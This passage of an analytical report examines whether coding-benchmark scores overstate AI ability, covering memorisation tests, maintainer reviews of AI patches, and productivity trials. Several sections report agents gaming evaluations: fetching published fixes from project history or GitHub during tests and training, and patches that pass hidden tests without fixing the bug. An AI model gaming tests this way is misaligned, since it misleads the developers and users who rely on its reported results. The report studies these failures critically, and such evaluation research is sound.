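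The 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knows Django well could often do too. The 18%, or about 90 tasks, is a better guide to how many fixes a model has memorised. But it can't be subtracted from a score, because a model may remember a fix it could have written anyway.

When OpenAI ran its test on SWE-bench Pro, no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. Pro's fixes are much longer than Verified's, so reproducing one in full would be harder even for a model that had seen it.

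### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested for a less obvious kind of memory. They gave models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed fixing. On SWE-bench Verified, the best models named a correct file up to 76% of the time. On projects outside SWE-bench, the best result was 53%.

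The outside projects included NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. Models have very likely trained on these widely used projects too, so general exposure to famous code doesn't easily explain the gap. In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again without a description. They measured how often runs of five tokens matched the original. The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks and no more than 18% on other benchmarks.

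The right file may be easier to guess in some projects than in others. Django keeps its username validators in a file called `validators.py`, while a project as large as PyTorch has many more wrong files to choose from. Liang and colleagues found that the projects in one of their comparison sets, a group of C# tasks, were similar in size to Verified's, averaging 717 files against 764. They also scored models separately on issues that don't mention a file path.

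Naming the right file is only the first step in a repair, so the 23-point gap doesn't mean a 23-point difference in resolve rate. It probably measures how much models have learned about the benchmark's projects. That knowledge helps a programmer who works on Django, but not a company with private code.

### Removing the tasks a model has probably seen

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated the effect on scores by removing suspect tasks. Their method flags a task for a particular model if it passes two checks:

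1. The model can complete rare snippets of the project's code more often than guessing would allow, which suggests that its developer trained it on the project.
2. The human fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. Developers usually train on recent copies of a project, so such a copy would contain the fix.

Wu and colleagues tested this on three models whose training data is public. Given one task that a model had seen and one that it hadn't, the method correctly identified the one it had seen about 90% of the time.

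For most of the top ten systems on Verified, the method flagged 326 of the 500 tasks. On the remaining tasks, the ten scores were lower by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values. The largest drop was for the OpenHands harness with Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 70.4% of all the tasks and 62.1% of the unflagged ones.

Some of that difference arises because the unflagged tasks are harder. Large fixes are presumably more likely to be rewritten later, so they are flagged less often. Tasks of one to four hours make up 8% of Verified but 14% of the unflagged tasks. If Sonnet 4 had kept its usual success rate at each level of difficulty, the harder mix would have lowered its score to 67.3%. Memory and any other differences between the tasks would account for the remaining 5 points or so.

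The drops were much larger on Multi-SWE-bench, which extends the SWE-bench format to other programming languages. Wu and colleagues used its 128 Java tasks and found the largest drop, 55.9%, for Meta's Llama 4, which solved 20 of the full set but only 4 of the 58 that remained. One more success among those 58 would have reduced the drop to 45%.

GPT-4's best score on Verified fell by 42.5%, while the scores of the leading models of mid-2025 fell by 5% to 10%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. The smaller drop suggests the benchmark could still show real progress between generations even though memory inflated individual scores.

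### Keeping the tasks and disguising the code

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by keeping the same tasks and changing how the code looked. They gave each project's files, classes and functions new names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issue, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug and the hidden tests stayed the same. All four models did worse:

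| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini's result isn't comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

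The new names caused most of the drop in scores. On their own, they lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, whereas rewording the issue did not lower the two GPT models' scores. Familiar names seem mainly to help models find their way around the code. On one Django task, a model needed 37 actions to fix the original code and 217 to fix the disguised version, and it submitted the same patch both times.

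Odd names, such as `LedgerSuite` for a set of database queries, could also make code harder for anyone to read. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which supports the explanation from memory. But the check is small. A drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

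Kadam found a similar pattern in shorter exercises while testing techniques meant to make AI-written code cleaner, faster or safer. On HumanEval+, a set of small problems that models have probably seen, one technique lowered a strong model's score by almost 10 points. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, none of the techniques changed the scores by more than chance could explain. Perhaps memorised solutions are easy to disrupt, but the strongest models also scored so high on HumanEval+ that they had little room to improve.

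### Finding the answer during the run

SWE-bench Pro's public test environments restored each project's code to its state before the fix but left later versions in the project's stored history. Engineers often read a project's history to understand its code, and a model that did the same could come across the fix. Dan and colleagues note that the original SWE-bench had the same fault earlier.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon measured how much access to the later history raised scores. They ran models in the public environments and again in copies without that history. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3, while other models' scores barely changed.

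The effect depends on how a model explores, which a single instruction can change. When Gupta and colleagues told two of Alibaba's Qwen models to look through the history, the models scored 17 and 21 points higher than in the cleaned environment.

These gains are far larger than the 0.7-point lead that GLM-5.1 held in April. They may explain why Z.ai reported 57.3% for Opus 4.6 when the usual figure is 53.4%. Gupta and colleagues got nearly the same result as Z.ai in the exposed environment, although a better harness could have had the same effect. If Z.ai did use that environment, GLM-5.1 had access to the same history, but whether this raised its score is unknown.

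Cleaning the history is not enough if the model can go online, as the model that copied hundreds of Pro fixes from GitHub did. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, describes how it closed both routes for its own tests. It warns that the official copies of the environments may still leave these routes open and its own repairs may be incomplete.

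Looking up answers during the test can't explain most of the high scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI removes each repository's later history and blocks network access, and it still measured Claude Opus 4.7 at 83%. These restrictions don't remove what a model learned in training, so that score may still include some memory of the answers.

### Why the fall from 70% to 23% doesn't measure memory

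The best early score on Pro's public tasks was 23.3%, according to OpenAI. Leading models were scoring above 70% on Verified at the time. Pro's tasks are also much harder, so the gap of about 47 points can't all be due to memory.

Difficulty has a large effect even within Verified. In Wu and colleagues' data, GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness solved 71.8% of Verified but only 14 of the 42 tasks (33%) that should take an engineer one to four hours. Those tasks come from the same well-known Python projects as the rest, and their fixes average 50 changed lines. Pro's fixes average 107 lines, and its tasks are in several languages. Difficulty could therefore account for most of the fall. Memory may have contributed too, since GPT-5 solved only 5 of the 21 longer tasks (24%) that Wu and colleagues did not flag, but with so few tasks the lower rate could be due to chance.

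Scale AI's $2 spending cap also affected the early scores, lowering GPT-5's by 16 points. The later rise on SWE-bench Pro, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, can't be attributed entirely to better skill, because some models were copying fixes by then.

Pro's private tasks are a better comparison, because they have the same format and the start-ups' code has never been public. Every model did worse on them, but the size of the drop depends on which public run you compare with. GPT-5 scored 15.7% on the private code, which is 26 points below its uncapped public score but only 10 below its capped one. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on the private code and 22.7% on the public tasks under the cap. That 4.9-point gap is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. If Scale AI ran the private tasks with the same cap, the smaller gaps are the fair ones.

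Even a fair gap could reflect harder code as well as memory. A model that wasn't trained on a fix may still have been trained on much of the public project's other code. Scores on Pro's 858 held-out tasks would be more informative, because those tasks also come from public projects but Scale AI has never released them.

### Practice on automatically built tasks

A developer can raise a model's score without using the benchmark's own tasks. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. For coding, the reward usually comes from running tests. Software can now build these training tasks in bulk, from old pull requests or by inserting bugs into working code, and they look much like the tasks in SWE-bench.

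This training rewards some habits that are useful in any codebase, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or checking that a change hasn't broken something else. It may also teach a model habits that help mainly on the benchmark, such as guessing which details a hidden test will check or stopping work as soon as the tests pass. The reward doesn't depend on whether the code is easy to maintain or whether the request made sense. Such training could therefore raise a SWE-bench score by ten points but help much less with a vague request about private code, even if the model never saw a benchmark task.

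Training sometimes rewards a model for finding a published fix instead of writing its own. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning, describes public collections of repair tasks that left the original fix in the project's history. After the developers removed that history from one collection, the model fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 audited sessions. In another collection, 11 of the 19 attempts that earned full marks depended on material fetched from the internet. A model trained on such rewards gets better at finding published fixes, which would raise its score on any benchmark with the same leak.

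There is little direct evidence on how well this practice transfers. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 145 worked solutions to automatically built tasks that strong models had failed until they received hints. The model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages such as Java and Rust, rose from 1.6% to 3.6%. The practice helped on new tasks, but they were of the same kind, so the result doesn't show whether the model improved at anything else. The model learned by imitating solutions rather than by reinforcement learning.

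Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are consistent with narrow gains. The model had a lot of this practice, and it came close to the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but not on Surge AI's test of engineering judgement. Showing that the practice caused this pattern would require comparing the model's scores on both tests before and after the extra training.

### Chinese and Western models in the same memory tests

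Wu and colleagues' results cover models from both countries, though they didn't set out to compare the two. For each model, the table gives the best submission on Verified and its score on the tasks they did not flag. Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3 date from December 2024, and the others from May to August 2025.

| Model | Developer | All 500 tasks | Unflagged tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | Google | 52.2% | 39.6% | 12.6 points |
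| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 42.0% | 26.4% | 15.6 points |
| Claude 4 | Anthropic | 76.8% | 70.1% | 6.7 points |
| Doubao-Seed | ByteDance | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | 69.6% | 62.6% | 7.0 points |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 points |

The scores on unflagged tasks have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the differences among the four newer models mean little. On Multi-SWE-bench, the drop averaged 29% of the original score for four Chinese models and 31% for seven Western ones. Those averages are also based on very few solved tasks, but they show no sign of a difference between Chinese and Western models.

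In Chen and colleagues' test, the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only Chinese model, fell the least when they disguised the code. The model also explored the most, and its average number of actions rose from 46 to 100 on the disguised code. The extra exploration may have made up for lost familiarity, so the smaller fall doesn't prove that it had memorised less.

Neither study includes a Kimi or GLM model, and OpenAI's February test covered only American models. It is therefore still unclear whether the Chinese models that led benchmarks in 2026 depend on memory more or less than their rivals. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so an outside evaluator could run the disguise test on current models from both countries.

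## Would maintainers accept the code that passes?

Maintainers would often reject code that passes the tests. METR asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written patches that had passed the hidden tests. It estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after adjusting for how strict the reviewers were. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and none was Chinese. Evidence on newer models is thinner and comes mostly from automatic checks.

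### How METR ran the reviews

For its study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 human-written "gold" patches. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

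METR submitted each patch as a pull request in a private copy of the project and asked the maintainers to review it as they normally would. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. The reviews differed from real ones in two ways. The projects' automatic checks weren't running, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also made acceptance easier by asking reviewers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the models to write any.

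Patches that failed the hidden tests counted as rejected. Correcting for the one unfair failure that METR found among them hardly changed the results.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although every one of them had really been merged. Most of their objections must have been minor, because they rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR treats 68% as full marks and divides every acceptance rate by it:

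```
adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68
example:        34% / 0.68 = 50%
```

By METR's counts, the average model passed the hidden tests on about 56% of the tasks. Maintainers accepted its code on about 21% of them, or just over 30% after the correction. The gap between the automatic score and the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points with the correction (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points without it.

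The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches. The true figure for human fixes could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. The correction also assumes that the maintainers judged human and model patches alike. They may have recognised some of the human fixes, since that code went into their own projects, and this would make the models look worse by comparison.

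The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may reflect that reviewer's strictness. When METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so objections to finishing touches don't fully explain the gap.

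METR also expressed the results as *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
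| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact time horizons are uncertain, because SWE-bench Verified's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. But the horizons are so much shorter when maintainers grade the code that the choice of grader clearly matters.

### Why the maintainers said no

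The maintainers could choose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor (for instance, too long or not in the project's style). The first two are false passes, which stronger tests could in principle catch. Those tests could still miss poor code, because a patch can behave perfectly and still be something a maintainer doesn't want to look after for years.

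The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got far more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Opus 4 gained little in acceptance over 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, it wrote a working patch whose only fault was its quality. That progress doesn't show up in a yes-or-no verdict. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models, and its horizon based on maintainers' verdicts was only half that of Opus 4, even though it passed the tests about as often.

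Some of what reviewers ask for can be tested automatically. *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a change meant to leave certain extra fields out of a program's output. A reviewer may also insist that the public format stay the same, so that code written for the old version keeps working. A patch can omit the fields but break the format. *SWE-Gate* has separate tests for such demands, and many patches that pass the ordinary tests fail these additional ones.

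In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, experts also judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. They reviewed only the patches on which two AI judges had disagreed, so the true number may be higher.

### Did acceptance rise as scores rose?

In METR's data, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The evidence for this slower rise is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, which drops GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so that subset provides no evidence of a slower rise. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

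Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the same data, that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year". It compared several trends by using each to predict every model's acceptance rate from the rates of the others. A flat line had the lowest squared error, 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for a rising line.

Five models are too few to support that conclusion. The two squared errors correspond to typical misses of about 10 and 11 points, which are nearly the same, and leaving out one of five points can change the fitted slope a lot. The sample also mixes flagship models with Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet line, and GPT-5's poor code quality lowers the later part of the trend. The post's claim that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for any model after Sonnet 4.5 is better supported.

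### Would better instructions or a round of review help?

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while contributors had usually revised the gold patches after a reviewer commented, as happened with the fix to Django's username check. METR thinks better prompts could resolve many of the complaints about quality and project standards.

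It also lists other limits. The issues were old, the projects' automatic checks were turned off, and all the patches came from one harness. The gold patches in the sample change only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to large features.

The reply about feedback seems right for many of the rejections, since a maintainer can ask for a shorter function in one sentence. But a better prompt won't necessarily close the gap. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, cite earlier work in which telling models to keep their changes small barely helped. They also had models justify every edit in their finished patches and drop the ones they couldn't justify. About 66% of the code blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded blocks, and they broke a working patch in 1.8% of cases.

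Neither experiment sent a maintainer's comments back to the model, which would be the proper test. Even if the model used the comments well, a patch that needs a round of review takes more of a maintainer's time than one that doesn't.

### Acceptance in live projects

Outside experiments, coding agents already submit pull requests that people can comment on and send back for revision. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) counts 33,596 such pull requests from five agents. People merged 71.5% and closed 21.6% without merging, and the rest were still open. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) breaks down the same number of pull requests by product, with merge rates of 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 65.2% for Cursor, 59.0% for Claude Code, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot.

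Codex supplied nearly two-thirds of the total. Without it, the overall merge rate falls to 51%.

These figures don't rank the products by code quality. The median Codex pull request got a decision in under an hour, against 13 hours for Copilot, which suggests that many Codex users were approving work they had requested themselves. The figures also depend on which pull requests are counted. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists Copilot at 55.0% instead of 43.0%, and the whole difference seems to come from excluding pull requests that were still open.

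Merge rates depend heavily on how receptive a project is to agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow code. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Some of that difference may reflect more skilful users in the more receptive projects.

Live merge rates are far above the 21% raw acceptance rate in METR's study, but the two are compatible because a person using an agent can discard a bad draft before anyone else sees it, and a reviewer can ask for changes. The live pull requests also include easier work, such as documentation changes, which had a merge rate of 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes, the main task in SWE-bench.

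Comparisons with human pull requests are consistent with METR's results. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two. In the first, popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. The second compared pull requests made with Claude Code to human ones by the same authors in the same projects, and the AI-assisted ones again did worse. The second comparison is better because it holds the author's reputation roughly constant.

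Agents' pull requests may also need more discussion. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although the ones that succeeded were merged sooner.

Bad code is only one reason live pull requests fail. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, many rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the request, it duplicated other work, or its build or tests failed. When reviewers did leave comments, their usual complaint was that the code didn't work. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) read 326 unmerged bug fixes by hand and sorted the reasons into 12 categories.

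All five agents are American products, and the merge rates are listed by product rather than by underlying model, so there is no separate rate for any Chinese model.

### Code by newer and Chinese models

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells Devin, comes closest to a maintainers' review of a Chinese model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects and listed what they would require before merging a solution. Tests and an AI judge apply these criteria to the models' patches, which the maintainers don't read. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

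One task asks for a helper function to print all of the program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, the first line will go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer's criteria rule this out, so the patch fails.

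Cognition reports scores for the full set, the hardest 100 tasks and the hardest 50. Subtracting one from another gives approximate scores for each third of the benchmark:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 (calculated) | 87% | 79% |
| Middle 50 (calculated) | 55% | 28% |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% |

K2.6 was the best open-weight model that Cognition tested, and it came fairly close to Opus 4.8 on the easiest third of the tasks. On the hardest 50, K2.6 scored close to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (4.7%), and Opus 4.8 was well ahead of both, as well as of GPT-5.5 (6.3%). The scores combine correctness with quality, so they don't show whether K2.6 lost points because its code didn't work or because it worked but was badly written.

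Even the best model scored low on the hardest tasks, although the prompts include each project's rules on style and testing. This is some evidence that clearer instructions alone don't produce acceptable code, but these tasks are also harder than METR's. The June figures are already dated because Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Goel and colleagues studied newer models, including Kimi K3, but measured only one aspect of quality. They took 7,660 passing patches by 18 models, removed one block of edits at a time, and reran the tests to see whether the block was needed. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' patches typically changed 2.3 times as many lines as the human fixes, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation, which a maintainer may well want.

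About 11% of the models' code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% for human developers. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers. Four showed no clear difference (Kimi K3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two GPT models), and three of Google's Gemini Flash models left more. A stricter check of how the code behaves reversed the average result and put the developers ahead by 4.5 points. That check favours the developers because it uses the human fix as its standard.

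Models with higher resolve rates did not write leaner code on SWE-bench Verified, and on DeepSWE, which has larger tasks, they tended to leave more unneeded code than weaker models.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared passing patches from an older and a newer Claude model, and from an older and a newer DeepSeek model, on tasks that both models in each pair had solved. The study used two programs to scan the patches for likely faults and poor structure. The fault scanner gave the same result for both patches on 66 of 71 Claude tasks and 52 of 56 DeepSeek tasks. So few pairs differed that the comparison could easily have missed a modest improvement.

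The two programs also gave conflicting results for the human fixes. One found new problems in about half of them, far more than in any model's patches, while the other rated them about the same as the models' patches. Scanners like these are a poor substitute for a maintainer's opinion, and no maintainer gave one on the DeepSeek patches.

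## Do models with higher scores make programmers more productive?

Better models probably make programmers faster, but by much less than the benchmark scores suggest. METR's two randomised trials found a slowdown in early 2025 and signs of a modest speed-up later that year. Surveys and AI labs' internal figures suggest gains of two times or more, but those numbers are easier to inflate. Both trials compared working with AI to working without it, rather than one model with another, so they can't show whether a model that scores ten points higher on SWE-bench saves programmers more time.

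### From a solved task to a faster team

A resolve rate measures how often a model's patches pass tests. A team's productivity is how much useful work it finishes in a given time, and writing code is only part of that work. Dubach (2026), a blogger who reviews research on AI coding tools, puts writing code at 25–35% of the development cycle.

Suppose a programmer spends 30% of a 40-hour week writing code and 20% reviewing colleagues' code. A new tool halves the coding time. Everyone on the team now produces more and longer changes, so review takes a quarter longer:

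```
Before:  12 coding +  8 review + 20 other = 40 hours
After:    6 coding + 10 review + 20 other = 36 hours
```

In this example, a tool that doubles coding speed cuts the total time for the same work by 10%, which raises output per hour by 11%. If review time grew by three-quarters, from 8 hours to 14, there would be no gain. Even a tool that wrote all the code instantly and added no review would leave 28 of the original 40 hours of work, so output could rise by at most 43%. Engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

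Failed attempts cost time too. Imagine a bug that takes an hour to fix by hand. Explaining it to a model takes 10 minutes and checking the patch takes 15, and if the patch is bad, the programmer still has to spend the hour:

```
expected time = 25 + (1 − success rate) × 60 minutes

success rate 40%:  61 minutes
success rate 50%:  55 minutes
success rate 80%:  37 minutes
```

With these numbers, the model has to succeed 42% of the time to break even. Success means producing a patch worth keeping, and METR's maintainers would have kept only about half of the patches that passed the tests. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points saves six minutes, but halving the checking time would save more. Resolve rates don't measure how easy a patch is to check.

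### METR's two trials

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

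Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR points out that leading models could already resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified at the time, so models with respectable scores could still slow developers down. Those models are now far out of date, and the 19% is no guide to current tools. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because much of the later evidence relies on people's own estimates.

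A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results in February. The trial included 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

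The trial probably missed many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Timing was also unreliable, because people who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

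An outside reanalysis supports part of that explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so holding back such tasks would lower the average. But 12% is far below the tenfold saving that one participant described, so either the most suitable tasks never entered the trial or developers were still too optimistic. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%.

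The shift from a slowdown to a probable speed-up is consistent with the rise in benchmark scores over the same year, but it could also have other causes. Developers had gained experience with AI, and many had switched to agents that work on their own for longer.

### Why surveys and work records give larger numbers

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said that the tasks they now did with AI would have taken three times as long without it. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording of the question. The gap arises partly because AI makes low-value work quick to do. For example, a researcher may use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but that the project hardly needed.

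Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The median respondent reported a gain of 1.3x for March 2025. METR's first trial was under way at that time and found a slowdown, though in a different group of people. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

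Asking engineers how many hours they save gives a smaller figure. In the *AI Impact Report* from DX, a company that sells productivity measurement, junior engineers who use AI every day report saving 4.9 hours a week. That is 12% of a 40-hour week, close to the result of the worked example.

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory, but they don't show how long the work would have taken without AI, so that still has to be estimated. METR (2026) had a language model estimate this for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. The estimated time savings on those tasks ranged from 1.5x to 13x, which METR's researcher treats as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

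Epoch AI used a similar method on 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an engineer over 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% comes from only two of 101 days, so the rise from 1% of 578 days in late 2025 is firmer evidence of a change. The time estimates are rough, because three AI judges assessed each pull request and, for the median one, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also calls its figures an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

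More code can also bring more problems after release. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to both higher output and greater instability. This is only an association, but it is consistent with the worked example, in which extra code creates work for someone else.

### What happens inside the labs

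Staff at AI labs get the newest models first and use them heavily, so a large effect should show up there early. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what this could mean for a researcher's total output. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, and AI sped up nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

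```
gain in total output = (gain in code) ^ (share of time spent coding)
                     = 8 ^ 0.5 = 2.8
```

This exceeds the 2x limit that Amdahl's law sets for a job that is half coding. The limit assumes that each piece of research needs the same mix of coding and other work as before, so the amount of code could also only double, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. In Kwa's model, researchers can instead use extra code in place of other work, for example by running an analysis they would once have reasoned through.

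However, the extra code may be worth less per line. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines on the tasks where they could use AI, probably 1.2 to 2.6 times as many. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is 4.4x rather than 8x. From that figure, a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code gives a gain of about 2x. Kwa's central guess is 2.5x, but others at METR disagree.

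Anthropic's code output rose along with benchmark scores. It was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when staff probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter, when they had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to directly linking scores to output, but output was measured in lines of code, and working habits were changing at the same time.

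A lab's progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes the lab's progress only 1.77 times as fast if computing power stays the same. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that the speed-up was "well short of" a doubling.

In November, METR published a longer investigation of Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived a 1.7x speed-up due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from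 their group, the AI Futures Project, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

The 1.7x figure is very uncertain. If AI's 80% share applies on a logarithmic scale, METR's range becomes roughly 1.2x to 2.4x, and the 80% is a guess. Anthropic also redacted parts of the report. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires a doubled pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic itself said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

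Using this result to judge benchmarks is somewhat circular, because part of the evidence for the doubled pace is Anthropic's faster rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines benchmark scores. If memorised answers or copied fixes inflate some of those scores, they could also inflate the measured pace of progress.

In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to faster releases. Faster releases are weak evidence of faster progress, because a lab can release models more often by making each improvement smaller.

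### How Agent Arena ranks models from real use

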